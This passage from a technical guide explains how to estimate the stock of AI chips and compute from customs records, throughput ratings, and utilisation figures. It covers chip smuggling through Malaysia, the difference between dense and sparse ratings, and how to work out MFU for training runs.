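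Other definitions of "AI-related trade" are broader still. The World Trade Organization's list has about 100 product lines and covers about 15% of world goods trade, while the three codes cover about 2%. In *Trade in AI-Related Products*, Waugh (2026) used a language model to sort the ten-digit US codes and classed 23% of American imports in 2025 as AI-related. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Much more than microchips*, this category includes electrical power equipment, cooling and telecommunications. A broad definition is reasonable for studying how data-centre construction affects the economy, but dividing such a total by the price of a GPU would give a meaningless chip count.

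Using just one of the three codes is also risky, because countries classify the same goods differently. The Federal Reserve's monthly data allow a comparison of American and Taiwanese records of the same trade. The sums for January to July 2025, in billions of dollars, are:

| Code | US imports from Taiwan, US records | Taiwan's exports to the US, Taiwanese records |
|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 | 27.6 | 19.1 |
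| 8471.80 | 8.8 | 32.7 |
| 8473.30 | 23.0 | 9.6 |
| All three | 59.4 | 61.5 |

Under customs code 8471.80 alone, Taiwan's records show 3.7 times as much trade as America's, but the totals differ by 3.5% when all three codes are included.

### From dollars to chips

The conversion takes five steps:

1. Choose the codes and the route, preferably a route on which AI hardware makes up most of the trade.
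2. Subtract a baseline, the value of trade under those codes before the AI boom.
3. Estimate what share of the remaining value is AI hardware.
4. Divide by a price per accelerator that matches the form shipped: bare chip, board, server or rack.
5. Subtract the chips that left the country again.

As a formula:

Chips remaining = (V − B) × a ÷ p − R

V is the recorded value, B the baseline, a the AI share, p the price per accelerator and R the number of chips re-exported.

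Subtracting the 2022 baseline removes about half of the recorded value of world imports. Imports under the three codes came to $272 billion in the first half of 2025. In 2022 they averaged $23.2 billion a month, or $139 billion over six months, and subtracting that leaves $133 billion.

This subtraction assumes that all other trade under the codes stayed constant, which is becoming harder to defend. In *China claims chip exports nearly doubled to $177 billion*, James (2026) attributed much of a 96% rise in the value of China's chip exports to higher memory prices. The average exported chip was worth about a dollar, so these were not AI accelerators. *Malaysia's exports surge 61.1 pct in October to record high* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that Malaysia's electronics exports were 58.5 billion ringgit (about $14 billion) higher in October 2026 than a year earlier. A Malaysian ministry credited global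 demand for semiconductors as well as the adoption of AI. An analyst who subtracts a 2022 baseline from the 2026 figures and counts the rest as AI hardware will overestimate the number of AI chips.

The quantity field can help with the third step. Dividing value by quantity gives the value per item. An item declared at $400,000 is probably a GPU server, while one declared at $2,000 is probably an ordinary computer. This works best on individual shipments, since a monthly average mixes the two. The quantity is not a chip count, because a rack of 72 GPUs and a single graphics card can each appear as one item.

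For the fourth step, a few cases give both a value and a number of chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling, quotes a report that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware containing at least 136,000 GPUs. That is about $34,000 per GPU, the same as the 2023 estimate for a complete H100 server. In the smuggling cases the study lists, the hardware cost between $25,000 and $38,000 per GPU at the manufacturer's price and about $50,000 when resold in China. The customs value per GPU can therefore double depending on which sale the declaration refers to.

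Values per server are harder to use because the number of GPUs in a server can vary. Malaysian customs officers seized two shipments of AI servers at Kuala Lumpur's main airport in 2026. The October shipment held 30 servers worth about $407,000 each (Fortune, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*, 2026). The June shipment held 72 servers worth about $180,000 each (The Next Web, *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export*, 2026). In an American case from March 2026, the price was about $227,000 per server (BISI, *AI Chip Smuggling*). If every server held eight GPUs, the values per GPU would be $51,000, $22,500 and $28,000. But if the June servers held only four GPUs each, the value would be $45,000 per GPU, and the shipment would contain half as many chips.

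Confusing currencies is another easy mistake. The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026) also reports the June seizure, with its value in Singapore dollars. Reading that figure as US dollars would overstate the value by almost 30%.

### Taiwan to Malaysia, April 2025

Malaysia imported $2.74 billion of GPUs from Taiwan in April 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025*. The figure came from Taiwan's International Trade Administration via a post on X. This route suits the method because it carried so little trade before the boom. A rise of 3,400% since 2023 implies a baseline of about $78 million, so subtracting it lowers the chip count by only 3%. March imports started even lower, rising from $3.4 million in 2023 to $402 million in 2024 and $1.87 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's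 *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*.

Ignoring the small baseline, the chip count depends on the AI share and the price:

| Share of the value that is AI servers | At $30,000 per accelerator | At $40,000 | At $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 91,000 | 69,000 | 55,000 |
| 75% | 69,000 | 51,000 | 41,000 |
| 50% | 46,000 | 34,000 | 27,000 |

The shipments contained about 55,000 to 91,000 chips if they were all AI servers, and fewer if they included other equipment. AI servers were probably a large share, because the shipments grew 35-fold in two years from almost nothing, and Malaysia's demand for ordinary computers can't have grown that much. The published total doesn't establish the exact share.

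It isn't clear what the total covers. Tom's Hardware calls the goods "computer systems" in its March report and "GPUs" in its April one. Fudzilla (2025) reported $3.4 billion of "processors" from Taiwan in two months, while the two Tom's Hardware figures add up to $4.6 billion for March and April. Anything more than a rough estimate should use the trade figures listed by code in Taiwan's own database.

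Multiplying April's figure by twelve would also be a mistake, because buyers were hurrying to get hardware before the AI Diffusion Rule, a planned US limit on chip exports, took effect. China's figures for the same spring show how large such a rush can be. Imports by China and Hong Kong under the three codes rose from $8.8 billion in February 2025 to $18.7 billion in March, then fell to $9.6 billion by June. March imports were more than 60% above the average for January to July.

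Some of the chips may not have stayed in Malaysia. Megaspeed, for example, which has data centres there, reportedly imported at least 136,000 GPUs, but Nvidia found servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 at the company's sites. The remaining 50,000 may have been in storage, in transit or in another country, and nobody has proved in court that they went to China. An estimate of Megaspeed's computing capacity based only on its imports would be almost 60% higher than one based on what Nvidia found.

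### Parts that cross several borders

Customs offices record a GPU every time it crosses a border, whatever it is attached to. Mexico is the most important case for the United States. According to de Soyres and colleagues, Mexico largely assembles high-tech hardware for the American market, and much of the AI-related equipment it imports comes from Taiwan. Waugh found that Mexico is a key market for both American imports and exports of AI-related products.

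Suppose a Taiwanese company ships 1,000 GPUs to Mexico at $25,000 each, and a Mexican factory builds them into servers and exports the servers to the United States at $34,000 per GPU. World import records contain $25 million for Mexico and $34 million for the United States, a total of $59 million. Dividing this by $34,000 gives about 1,700 GPUs, when there are only 1,000. If the American buyer then sends the servers to a data centre in Malaysia, another $34 million enters the records and the count rises to about 2,700.

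Subtracting exports from imports solves the problem only if the analyst converts both to chips first. Mexico imported $25 million and exported $34 million, so its net imports in dollars are minus $9 million, which implies a negative number of chips. It imported 1,000 chips and exported the same number, so the correct answer is zero. The $9 million is the value of the other server parts and the assembly work.

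The world total probably includes a lot of double counting. After subtracting the baseline, imports under the three codes came to $133 billion in the first half of 2025. Nvidia's Compute revenue was about $35 billion a quarter that spring, or $70 billion over half a year. The difference comes partly from other vendors' chips, server parts that Nvidia doesn't sell, growth in ordinary computer trade, and goods counted again each time they cross a border. The totals don't show how much each contributes. Nvidia's accounts are clearly the better source for the number of chips in the world, but customs records are more useful for working out where the chips went.

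One way to avoid double counting is to count each chip once, as it leaves Taiwan, and use later trade records only to assign it to a final country. This doesn't work for chips that China makes for itself, which may never cross a border.

### Mirror statistics

Every legal shipment between two countries should appear twice, once in the exporter's records and once in the importer's. Comparing the two sets of records, known as mirror statistics, can reveal trade that is missing from one of them. But the records never match exactly, so it helps to know how large an ordinary discrepancy is.

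Trade between Taiwan and the United States provides a benchmark for how much import and export records differ. In January 2025, the US recorded $5.1 billion of imports from Taiwan under the three codes, while Taiwan recorded $3.7 billion of exports to the US. In February, the US figure was $5.3 billion and Taiwan's was $7.3 billion. A gap of almost 40% in a single month, in either direction, is therefore not unusual, even between two countries with good statistics. Over seven months, the gap shrinks to 3.5%, as the earlier table shows.

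The records for Malaysia and China disagree by far more. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, more than six times the $0.6 billion of exports that Malaysia recorded. If the missing $3.2 billion of trade consisted of AI servers, it would amount to 64,000 to 107,000 chips at $30,000 to $50,000 per accelerator.

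Smuggling would produce this pattern, because smugglers have less reason to hide the goods from Chinese customs than from Malaysian customs. Malaysia has required a permit to export American AI chips since 2025. Selling chips that fall under US export controls is legal in China, so an importer there has much less to fear from an accurate declaration. The two seizures show how traders can keep servers out of Malaysia's export figures. They had declared one shipment as "computer components" and the other as electric components, and both were in the airport's free trade zone awaiting re-export. Customs officials linked the October shipment to a syndicate behind five attempted smuggling operations. Filling the gap would take about 260 shipments of that size, or eleven a month for two years.

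There are also innocent reasons for such gaps, and some of them are easier to rule out than others.

Goods that left Malaysia in December 2023 and arrived in January 2024 would be in China's total but not Malaysia's. To explain the gap, they would have to be worth more than five times all the server exports Malaysia recorded in the next two years.

**Valuation.** Import values usually include freight and insurance, and export values usually don't. A middleman may also raise the price. Epoch AI suggests that smuggled chips resell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Even if every server in Malaysia's records doubled in price before reaching China, the $0.6 billion would become $1.2 billion, which explains less than a fifth of the gap.

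Malaysia might classify a shipment as parts when China classifies it as servers. The American and Taiwanese figures for 8471.80 differ by a factor of 3.7 for this reason, with no smuggling involved. Comparing all three codes on both sides is therefore much stronger than comparing only one.

**Transit.** Importing countries normally record where goods originated, while exporting countries record the last known destination. If a factory in Malaysia assembles a server and sells it to a buyer in China through a dealer in Singapore, Malaysia records an export to Singapore and China records an import from Malaysia. Goods that only pass through a free trade zone may not enter Malaysia's export statistics.

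Differences in timing and valuation are too small to explain much of the gap, so the serious alternatives to smuggling are transit and differences in classification. The Chinese figures are good evidence that about $3 billion more in servers reached China than Malaysia's export records show. They are weaker evidence that the servers held restricted chips, because ordinary servers have the same customs codes. Juniewicz describes the data as "consistent with" smuggling, which is about right.

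The gap isn't an upper limit on smuggling either. If a smuggler takes a Taiwanese server through Malaysia and the importer correctly declares its origin as Taiwan, China's records may not connect it with Malaysia. Goods declared as something other than servers in both countries would leave no gap. The missing $3.2 billion is also modest beside Malaysia's own imports, since Taiwan shipped $5.7 billion of hardware there in January, March and April 2025 alone. Even if all of the missing goods were AI servers, most of what Malaysia bought either stayed there or left by a route this comparison doesn't cover.

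Unlike monthly totals, records of individual shipments can identify the chips, but they capture only a small part of the trade. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, or 0.4% of the gap in the Malaysian figures. C4ADS expects its findings to understate the real volume, because it counted only chips that the documents mentioned explicitly and would miss smuggled chips declared as "electric components".

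### Shares of world computing power

In October 2026, Epoch AI released a database of AI chip imports that uses customs records to estimate how much computing power each country has acquired. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises the main result, which is that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Customs records don't cover chips that China makes and uses at home, so Epoch AI uses data on domestic production to include them in the 10%.

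Taiwanese plants package nearly all advanced AI chips, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). The method relies on this because it gives most of the trade a common starting point. Each country's share is easier to estimate than the total. If the assumed price per accelerator is 20% too high everywhere, every country's chip count is too low by the same proportion and the shares don't change. They do change if the error differs between countries, for example because one buys more complete racks and another buys more bare boards.

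The American share is still rising. 何 reported that it reached 78% of newly acquired computing power in the first half of 2026. Smuggling adds more uncertainty to China's share than to America's. Epoch AI's central estimate is that the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025 was about 3% of the world's stock. Assigning those chips to a transit country instead of China would therefore change China's share, which is only about 10%, by several percentage points.

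By number of chips, China's share is about 18%, so its average chip is about half as fast as the average chip elsewhere. This gap is attributed to export controls and China's greater reliance on slower models.

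## Converting a mixed set of chips into peak throughput

Once the chips are counted, the next step is to look up each model's peak throughput. One chip can have several official ratings, though, and the highest may be four times the lowest.

### One chip, several ratings

The H100's ratings for matrix arithmetic are as follows, in trillions of FLOP/s:

| Number format | Dense (without sparsity) | Sparse (with sparsity) |
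|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 989 | 1,979 |
| 8-bit | 1,979 | 3,958 |

The sparse ratings rely on 2:4 structured sparsity. If two of every four neighbouring values are zero, the chip can skip them and finish in half the time. A model doesn't have zeros in that pattern unless its developer prunes it to fit, so estimates of computing capacity should use the dense ratings.

Nvidia's data sheet prints only sparse ratings, which are easy to mistake for dense ones. The number 989, which is the dense 16-bit rating, appears there as the sparse rating for another format, TF32. The number 1,979 is also ambiguous because it is both the sparse 16-bit rating and the dense 8-bit rating.

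Totals for a whole country can also be ambiguous about number format and sparsity. A reader commenting on ChinaTalk's estimate cited a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1,590,000 petaFLOP/s (1 petaFLOP is 10¹⁵ operations) at the end of 2025. That equals 1.6 million H100s if it is a dense 16-bit figure, 800,000 if it is dense 8-bit, and 400,000 if it is sparse 8-bit.

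### Reading the rest of the specification

Halving the sparse rating gives the dense rating for the H100, but not for every chip. Nvidia rates the DGX B300, a server with eight B300s, at 144 petaFLOP/s for 4-bit computation with sparsity and 108 without. The older DGX B200 has the same sparse rating but a dense rating of only 72. Comparing the headline sparse ratings would therefore miss that the DGX B300 is 50% faster at dense 4-bit computation.

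Nvidia's labelling also varies. Its web page for the DGX B200 lists one 8-bit figure, 72 petaFLOP/s, while the data sheet for the same server (Nvidia, 2026) lists 72 with sparsity and 36 without. Dividing 72 by the server's eight GPUs would therefore give 9 petaFLOP/s per chip, twice the dense rating of 4.5.

Even specialist journalists can mix dense and sparse ratings. A table in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* appears to compare a dense rating for the B200 with a sparse one for the B300. It lists 8-bit speeds of 4.5 petaFLOP/s for the B200 and 10 for the B300, but Lockwood's technical notes on the B300 list 5 petaFLOP/s dense and 10 sparse for its fastest version. With dense ratings for both, the B300 is about 10% faster, although the table makes it look more than twice as fast.

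A rating also assumes a clock speed. Peak throughput is the number of arithmetic units, times the operations each completes per clock cycle, times the cycles per second. A chip with 500 units that each complete 1,000 operations per cycle would peak at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with a 2 GHz clock. Vendors normally use the boost clock to calculate the rating, which is the highest speed a chip reaches when it has enough power and cooling. Under sustained heavy load, a chip may hit its power limit and slow down. At 1.6 GHz, the chip in this example would reach only 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, 20% below its rating, even with every unit busy on every cycle.

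Versions of a chip with the same name can have different power limits and speeds. The H100 SXM, the version in large AI servers, can draw up to 700 watts. The PCIe version, a card that fits ordinary servers, draws at most 350 watts, and its rated speed is 24% lower. Counting PCIe cards as SXM modules would overstate their speed by 31%.

Finally, a rating can cover more than one GPU. Nvidia's DGX ratings cover eight. An older data sheet rates the H100 NVL at 7,916 trillion sparse 8-bit FLOP/s for a pair of cards, or 3,958 trillion each. Nvidia's current page gives 3,341 trillion for one card, which is 16% lower, so the estimate also depends on which edition of the data sheet is used.

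If a shipment count is in packages, the throughput rating has to cover the whole package. The usual rating for Blackwell covers a package with two dies. Google's TPU 8i Max, a version of its newest TPU, puts two chips on one package, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reworks TPU silicon into specialized systems for agents and security*.

### Peak speeds of the main chips

The table gives dense ratings per package, in trillions of FLOP/s. The H100 and the two DGX entries come from Nvidia's specifications, except for the B300's 8-bit speed, which Lockwood describes as similar to the B200's. The GB300 row also comes from Lockwood's notes and covers the B300 as it runs in Nvidia's large racks.

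The TPUv7 rating comes from Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time* gives the 4-bit ratings of the newest Google, Nvidia and AMD chips. The Google figures in that article come from Google's technical description, *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026).

| Chip | 8-bit | 4-bit | H100e |
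|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 SXM | 1,979 | – | 1.0 |
| Nvidia H100 PCIe | 1,513 | – | 0.76 |
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | – | 0.15 |
| Nvidia B200 (DGX) | 4,500 | 9,000 | 2.3 |
| Nvidia B300 (DGX) | about 4,500 | 13,500 | 2.3 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 2.5 |
| Nvidia Rubin | – | 35,000 | – |
| Google TPUv7 | 4,614 | – | 2.3 |
| Google TPU 8t | – | 12,600 | – |
| Google TPU 8i | – | 10,100 | – |
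| Amazon Trainium2 | about 1,300 | – | 0.66 |
| AMD MI455X | – | 40,000 | – |

For other chips, Epoch AI keeps a database of more than 180 accelerators, compiled mostly from data sheets, though many entries have gaps.

A chip with a higher rating isn't necessarily better at a particular job. Rubin's 4-bit rating is three and a half times the TPU 8i's, but Broadcom's chief executive told investors that the TPU 8i's performance is comparable or better, CRN reported. He has an interest in saying so, but he could be right, since fast memory can make up for slower arithmetic when a chip answers users' requests, as it does in the H20. Epoch AI considers H100e conversions most accurate for training.

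### How the choice of format changes the total

The speed ratios between most chips are nearly the same at 16 bits as at 8, but they change at 4 bits. The GB300 is three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8, the B200 is twice as fast, and the H100's data sheet lists no 4-bit rating.

The ranking of chips can therefore depend on the number format used to compare them. At 8 bits, Google's TPUv7 is slightly faster than the B200. But if the TPUv7 gains no speed from 4-bit numbers, the B200 is nearly twice as fast when each chip uses its fastest format.

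The choice of precision also changes the total. One million GB300s and one million TPUv7s add up to 4.9 million H100e at 8 bits. Using the GB300's 4-bit rating instead, and changing nothing else, roughly doubles the total to 9.9 million and raises the GB300s' share from 52% to 76%.

Even "8-bit" can be too vague, because a chip may run at very different speeds in INT8, an 8-bit format for whole numbers, and FP8, an 8-bit format for numbers with a fractional part. Nvidia cut back on INT8 in the B300 to make room for faster 4-bit arithmetic. Lockwood lists the GB300 at 165 trillion INT8 operations per second, a twelfth of the H100's rate, but in FP8 the GB300 is two and a half times as fast as the H100. Epoch AI avoids this problem by counting operations in either format and using the chip's maximum.

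For a stock of chips from several generations, dense 8-bit speed is the best common measure because most of the chips have a usable rating for it. A 4-bit total makes sense only for work that developers do in 4 bits. Multiplying either total by an MFU gives a valid result only if the MFU was calculated using the same kind of peak.

Forecasters should also separate gains in speed from gains due to smaller number formats. Rubin's 4-bit rating is almost 18 times the H100's 8-bit rating. If Rubin is half as fast at 8 bits, it is about nine times as fast as the H100 in the same format, and the
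remaining factor of two comes from the switch to 4 bits. Growth from smaller formats can't continue for long, since Epoch AI sees little or no room for them to shrink below 4 bits.

### Total processing performance

Total processing performance (TPP), the measure in US export rules, largely corrects for differences in format:

TPP = peak (in trillions of operations per second) × bits

For the H100, 989 × 16 and 1,979 × 8 both give about 15,800. Only the dense ratings match the published score.

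TPP and the 8-bit H100e give the same value relative to an H100 whenever a chip's speed doubles each time the bit width halves, as the H20's does. They give different values for a chip that is no faster at 8 bits than at 16. For example, a chip that does 300 trillion operations per second at both widths has a 16-bit TPP of 4,800, or 0.30 of an H100's, but only 0.15 of an H100's 8-bit speed.

The opposite happens with chips that are unusually fast at 4 bits. A GB300's TPP is 40,000 at 8 bits and 60,000 at 4 bits, which are 2.5 and 3.8 times the H100's score. A TPP-based total that uses each chip's highest score therefore gives the newest Nvidia chips about 50% more weight than Epoch AI's unit does. Dean's forecast uses TPP, so this difference needs checking before anyone compares its figures for recent years with Epoch AI's.

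### Disputed ratings of Chinese chips

Chinese designers publish less about their chips, and the available figures conflict. For Huawei's Ascend 910B, Epoch AI found 16-bit ratings from 280 to 400 trillion FLOP/s, depending on the variant, with 320 trillion the most common. The newer 910C's 16-bit ratings range only from 780 to 800 trillion, but it has no published 8-bit rating, so Epoch AI assumes it is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, like the 910B.

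| Chip | 16-bit | 8-bit | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B | 280–400 | 560–800 | 0.28–0.40 |
| Ascend 910C | 780–800 | 1,500–1,600 (assumed) | 0.76–0.81 |

ChinaTalk counts 600,000 of the 910B, which would be between 170,000 and 243,000 H100e depending on the rating. Its own figure is about 202,000.

The assumption about the 910C matters more in principle, because its H100e value would halve if the chip had no 8-bit speed-up. But comparing it with the H100 at 16 bits, where the 910C does have published ratings, also gives about 0.8 of an H100. The value is therefore a reasonable measure of 16-bit capacity, regardless of the chip's 8-bit speed.

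For Cambricon's Siyuan 590, three published figures can't all be right. Epoch AI uses an 8-bit rating of 512 trillion operations per second, reported in the press. The brokerage Bernstein gives a TPP of 4,493. A slide said to be from a talk by Cambricon's co-founder gives a 16-bit speed of 345 trillion FLOP/s. Applied to the roughly 110,000 chips that Cambricon sold in 2025, they lead to different totals:

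| Published figure | Implied TPP | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 trillion at 8 bits | 4,096 | 0.26 | 28,500 |
| TPP of 4,493 | 4,493 | 0.28 | 31,300 |
| 345 trillion at 16 bits | 5,520 | 0.35 | 38,400 |

Epoch AI's choice gives the lowest of the three. Press reports put the chip at about 80% of the performance of Nvidia's older A100, which lends this choice some support because 512 trillion is 82% of the A100's 8-bit rating. But the reports don't specify how they measure performance, and the 16-bit figure could also be correct if the chip is less than twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. A range of 0.26 to 0.35 is safer than a single number.

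These figures are all rated specifications. ChinaTalk considers it an open question how well Huawei's chips and software perform in practice, and doubts Chinese chips' promised specifications more than Nvidia's. Any shortfall between rated and real speed reduces delivered compute, so it belongs in the utilisation estimate. Lowering the peak as well would count it twice.

### From revenue shares to computing power

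Once the ratings are settled, the remaining input is the chip mix, the share of each model in the set. Companies and analysts often describe the mix in revenue, and an analyst has to convert revenue shares into unit shares before multiplying by speed:

Unit share of a model = (its revenue share ÷ its price) ÷ (the sum of the same ratio for all models)

Suppose a vendor earns half its revenue from a $12,000 chip and half from a $38,000 chip, roughly the prices of an H20 and a B200. For each $100 of revenue, it sells 50 ÷ 12,000 of the cheaper chip and 50 ÷ 38,000 of the more expensive one, so the cheaper chip makes up 76% of units and the more expensive one 24%.

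The H20s then make up 76% of units but supply only 16% of the computing power, because each is worth 0.15 H100e, compared with 2.5 for a B200 in a rack. The average chip is worth 0.71 H100e. Treating the revenue shares as unit shares would give an average of 1.3 H100e, almost twice as much.

Nvidia's quarter that ended in April 2025 is a real case. Blackwell made up nearly 70% of its compute revenue and the H20 about 13%, which leaves about 17% for the H100 and H200. With prices near the middle of Epoch AI's ranges, the shares work out as follows:

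| Chip | Share of revenue | Assumed price | Share of units | Share of computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 70% | $37,000 | 51% | 85% |
| H100 and H200 | 17% | $25,600 | 18% | 12% |
| H20 | 13% | $11,400 | 31% | 3% |

Nearly a third of the chips supplied about 3% of the computing power. The average chip provided 1.5 H100e. Treating revenue shares as unit shares gives 1.9 H100e, which is 29% too high.

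The conversion matters most when the set contains both very slow and very fast chips. China's 1,495,352 H20s are equal to about 224,000 H100e. The same number of B200s, at 2.5 H100e each, would be equal to about 3.7 million H100e, which is nearly 17 times as much and more than ChinaTalk's central estimate for all the computing power available to China.

The value of 2.5 applies to a Blackwell GPU in one of Nvidia's GB200 or GB300 systems, which according to Epoch AI has a rating about 10% higher than a standalone B200 or B300. For B200s in eight-GPU servers, the value is about 2.3, which lowers the total to 3.4 million. ChinaTalk uses about 2.5 for the B200 in its discussion of smuggling, which is about 10% too high if smugglers mostly move eight-GPU servers.

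Chips with the same brand name can differ widely in speed. In Epoch AI's sales data, 20,656 of Google's old TPU v4i chips equal 1,440 H100e, or 0.07 each. One TPUv7 has the throughput of 33 TPU v4i chips. A company reported to have "100,000 TPUs" could therefore have anywhere from 7,000 to more than 230,000 H100e.

When analysts' estimates of computing power disagree, the mix of chips can also matter more than the count. For Huawei's 2025 production, SemiAnalysis projected 152,000 of the 910B and 653,000 of the 910C, while Bernstein expected 350,000 of each. A 910B counts as 0.32 H100e and a 910C as 0.78. SemiAnalysis's total is 15% higher in units but 45% higher in computing power, about 558,000 H100e against 385,000, mostly because it includes a larger share of 910Cs.

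### Broadcom's third quarter of 2026

The average computing power per chip can change quickly. The figures in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (You, 2026) imply that Broadcom shipped about 485,000 TPUs with a combined 1 million H100e in the second quarter, or 2.1 each, and roughly 800,000 with a combined 2 million H100e in the third, or 2.5 each. Total computing power doubled while the number of chips rose by about 65%. An analyst who multiplied the third-quarter unit count by the second-quarter average would have estimated 1.65 million H100e, about 17% too low.

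The second-quarter average is below the TPUv7's 2.3 H100e, so Broadcom's shipments must have included some slower, older TPUs. For example, a mix of 80% TPUv7s and 20% chips worth 1 H100e each would produce that average.

The third-quarter average is above 2.3, so if the figures are exact, some of the chips were faster than a TPUv7. The TPU 8i is a likely candidate, because Broadcom had begun production shipments of it by then. If it runs half as fast at 8 bits as at 4, it is worth about 2.6 H100e. Rounding could also explain the higher average, since 840,000 chips and 1.95 million H100e would give an average of 2.3.

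### Bounding the total when the mix is unknown

Sometimes only the total number of chips, the amount of money spent or the available power is known. Peak throughput can still be estimated as a range, but the width of that range depends on which of these figures is known.

For a given chip count, the lower bound assumes that every chip is the slowest plausible model, and the upper bound assumes that every chip is the fastest. For example, the US Commerce Department's estimate of 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025 would mean about 64,000 H100e if they were all 910Bs and 156,000 if they were all 910Cs. SemiAnalysis's estimate of the mix would give about 139,000 and Bernstein's about 110,000, so even two conflicting estimates narrow the range considerably.

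Total spending on chips usually gives a narrower range for computing capacity than the number of chips does, because faster chips tend to cost more. A billion dollars buys about 83,000 H20s at $12,000 each, equivalent to 12,500 H100s. It buys about 26,000 B200s at $38,000 each, equivalent to 66,000 H100s. The upper bound is about five times the lower one, whereas for a fixed number of chips it would be 17 times.

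That advantage disappears if the analyst handles price and speed separately instead of keeping each chip's price with its speed. The same billion dollars could buy 26,000 to 83,000 chips, and each could provide 0.15 to 2.5 H100e. Multiplying the low values together and the high values together gives a range of about 4,000 to 208,000 H100e. The upper end is unrealistic because it assumes B200s sell at the price of H20s.

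Power capacity can be divided among chip types in the same way. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* estimates OpenAI's mix by assuming that the chips OpenAI added in a year had the same mix as Nvidia's overall sales, after allowing a few months for installation. In its example, 100 megawatts of capacity is added in a year when Nvidia sold equal numbers of H100s and A100s. Including the rest of the server, each H100 needs 1,500 watts and each A100 needs 1,000, so the H100s would take 60% of the power and the A100s 40%, which comes to 40,000 of each.

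An A100 counts as about 0.32 H100 equivalents (H100e), so the 80,000 chips add up to roughly 53,000 H100e. If all the power went to A100s, the total would be about 32,000 H100e, and if it all went to H100s, about 67,000. Even if the mix is unknown, the upper bound is only about twice the lower bound, because the faster chip also uses more power.

A vendor's overall sales mix is a sensible starting point for estimating an ordinary buyer's mix, but it can be badly wrong for an unusual buyer. A laboratory with early access to new chips will have faster chips on average than the vendor's overall mix. In early 2025, a Chinese buyer could legally get H20s but not B200s, so applying Nvidia's worldwide average of 1.5 H100e per chip would have overstated the buyer's computing power tenfold.

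Release dates can rule out part of the range. The think tank CNAS estimated that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024. ChinaTalk counted each as one H100e, reasoning that smugglers favour the best chips and that Nvidia only began shipping Blackwell at the end of that year. The same number of chips a year later could have equalled up to 350,000 H100e.

Production totals lower the upper bound for large sets. Take the 5 million Hopper and Blackwell GPUs that Nvidia shipped outside China by October 2025. If all of them were Blackwells, at 2.5 H100e each, they would total 12.5 million H100e. But Nvidia had shipped only about 3 million Blackwell packages by then, so at least 2 million of the chips must have been Hoppers, and the total can't exceed 9.5 million H100e. Assigning the fastest model first, up to the number that exists, and then the next fastest gives the highest possible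 total.

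## How much of peak speed training reaches

A chip that works on a training run around the clock still does far less arithmetic than its rating implies. Developers measure the shortfall with model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), the U in the formula for delivered compute. Reported values range from about 10% to nearly 60%, so a careless choice of MFU can cause a larger error than the factor of 1.8 in the first Trainium2 estimate.

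### The formula

MFU = (tokens per second × 6 × active parameters) ÷ (chips × peak throughput per chip)

Tokens are the word fragments a language model processes, and parameters are the numbers training adjusts. The top line is the arithmetic the model itself requires, and the bottom line is what the chips could do at their rated speed. According to Nvidia (2026), Chowdhery and colleagues at Google introduced the measure in their 2022 paper on the language model PaLM.

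*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains the 6 by counting operations. Running a token through the model (the forward pass) takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters (the backward pass) takes about twice as many operations, for a total of about six per parameter.

The formula for model FLOP utilization (MFU) counts only active parameters, the ones a model uses to process a given token. Many recent models are mixtures of experts (MoE), which send each token through a few of their many blocks of parameters, called experts. Beam, a model from the AI company Reflection, has 501.3 billion parameters but uses only 23.4 billion for any one token. Using the total would make the MFU about 21 times too high.

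Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives enough detail to work through the calculation for the main training stage, which used 6,144 Nvidia GB300s:

- Work done: 6 × 23.4 billion parameters × 23.8 trillion tokens = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- Time: 21.9 days, or 1.89 million seconds
- Speed reached: 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s
- Peak speed: 6,144 chips × 2,250 trillion = 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s
- Speed reached ÷ peak: about 13%

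Reflection itself reports an MFU of 21% during steady running. Most of the difference is time lost to interruptions and slow restarts, which that figure excludes.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to calculate training speed from MFU. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained Llama 3 405B on up to 16,000 H100s and reached an MFU of about 41% in the main stage. Since the H100's 16-bit peak is 989 trillion FLOP/s, each chip performed roughly 400 trillion operations a second. Each token took 6 × 405 billion operations, so one H100 processed about 165 tokens a second.

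This simple version omits attention, the step in which the model compares each token with others in the text. The fuller formula adds 12 × layers × width × sequence length to the operations per token, where width is the length of the list of numbers representing each token and sequence length is the number of tokens the model handles together. The addition is small for a large model trained on short sequences. Meta trained LLaMA 65B at 380 tokens a second on each A100, which is an MFU of 47.5% by the simple formula, while *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) gives 49.5%. But *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) describes a model of about 8 billion parameters in which attention supplies 22% of the operations, so omitting it would lower the calculated MFU by the same proportion with no change in training speed.

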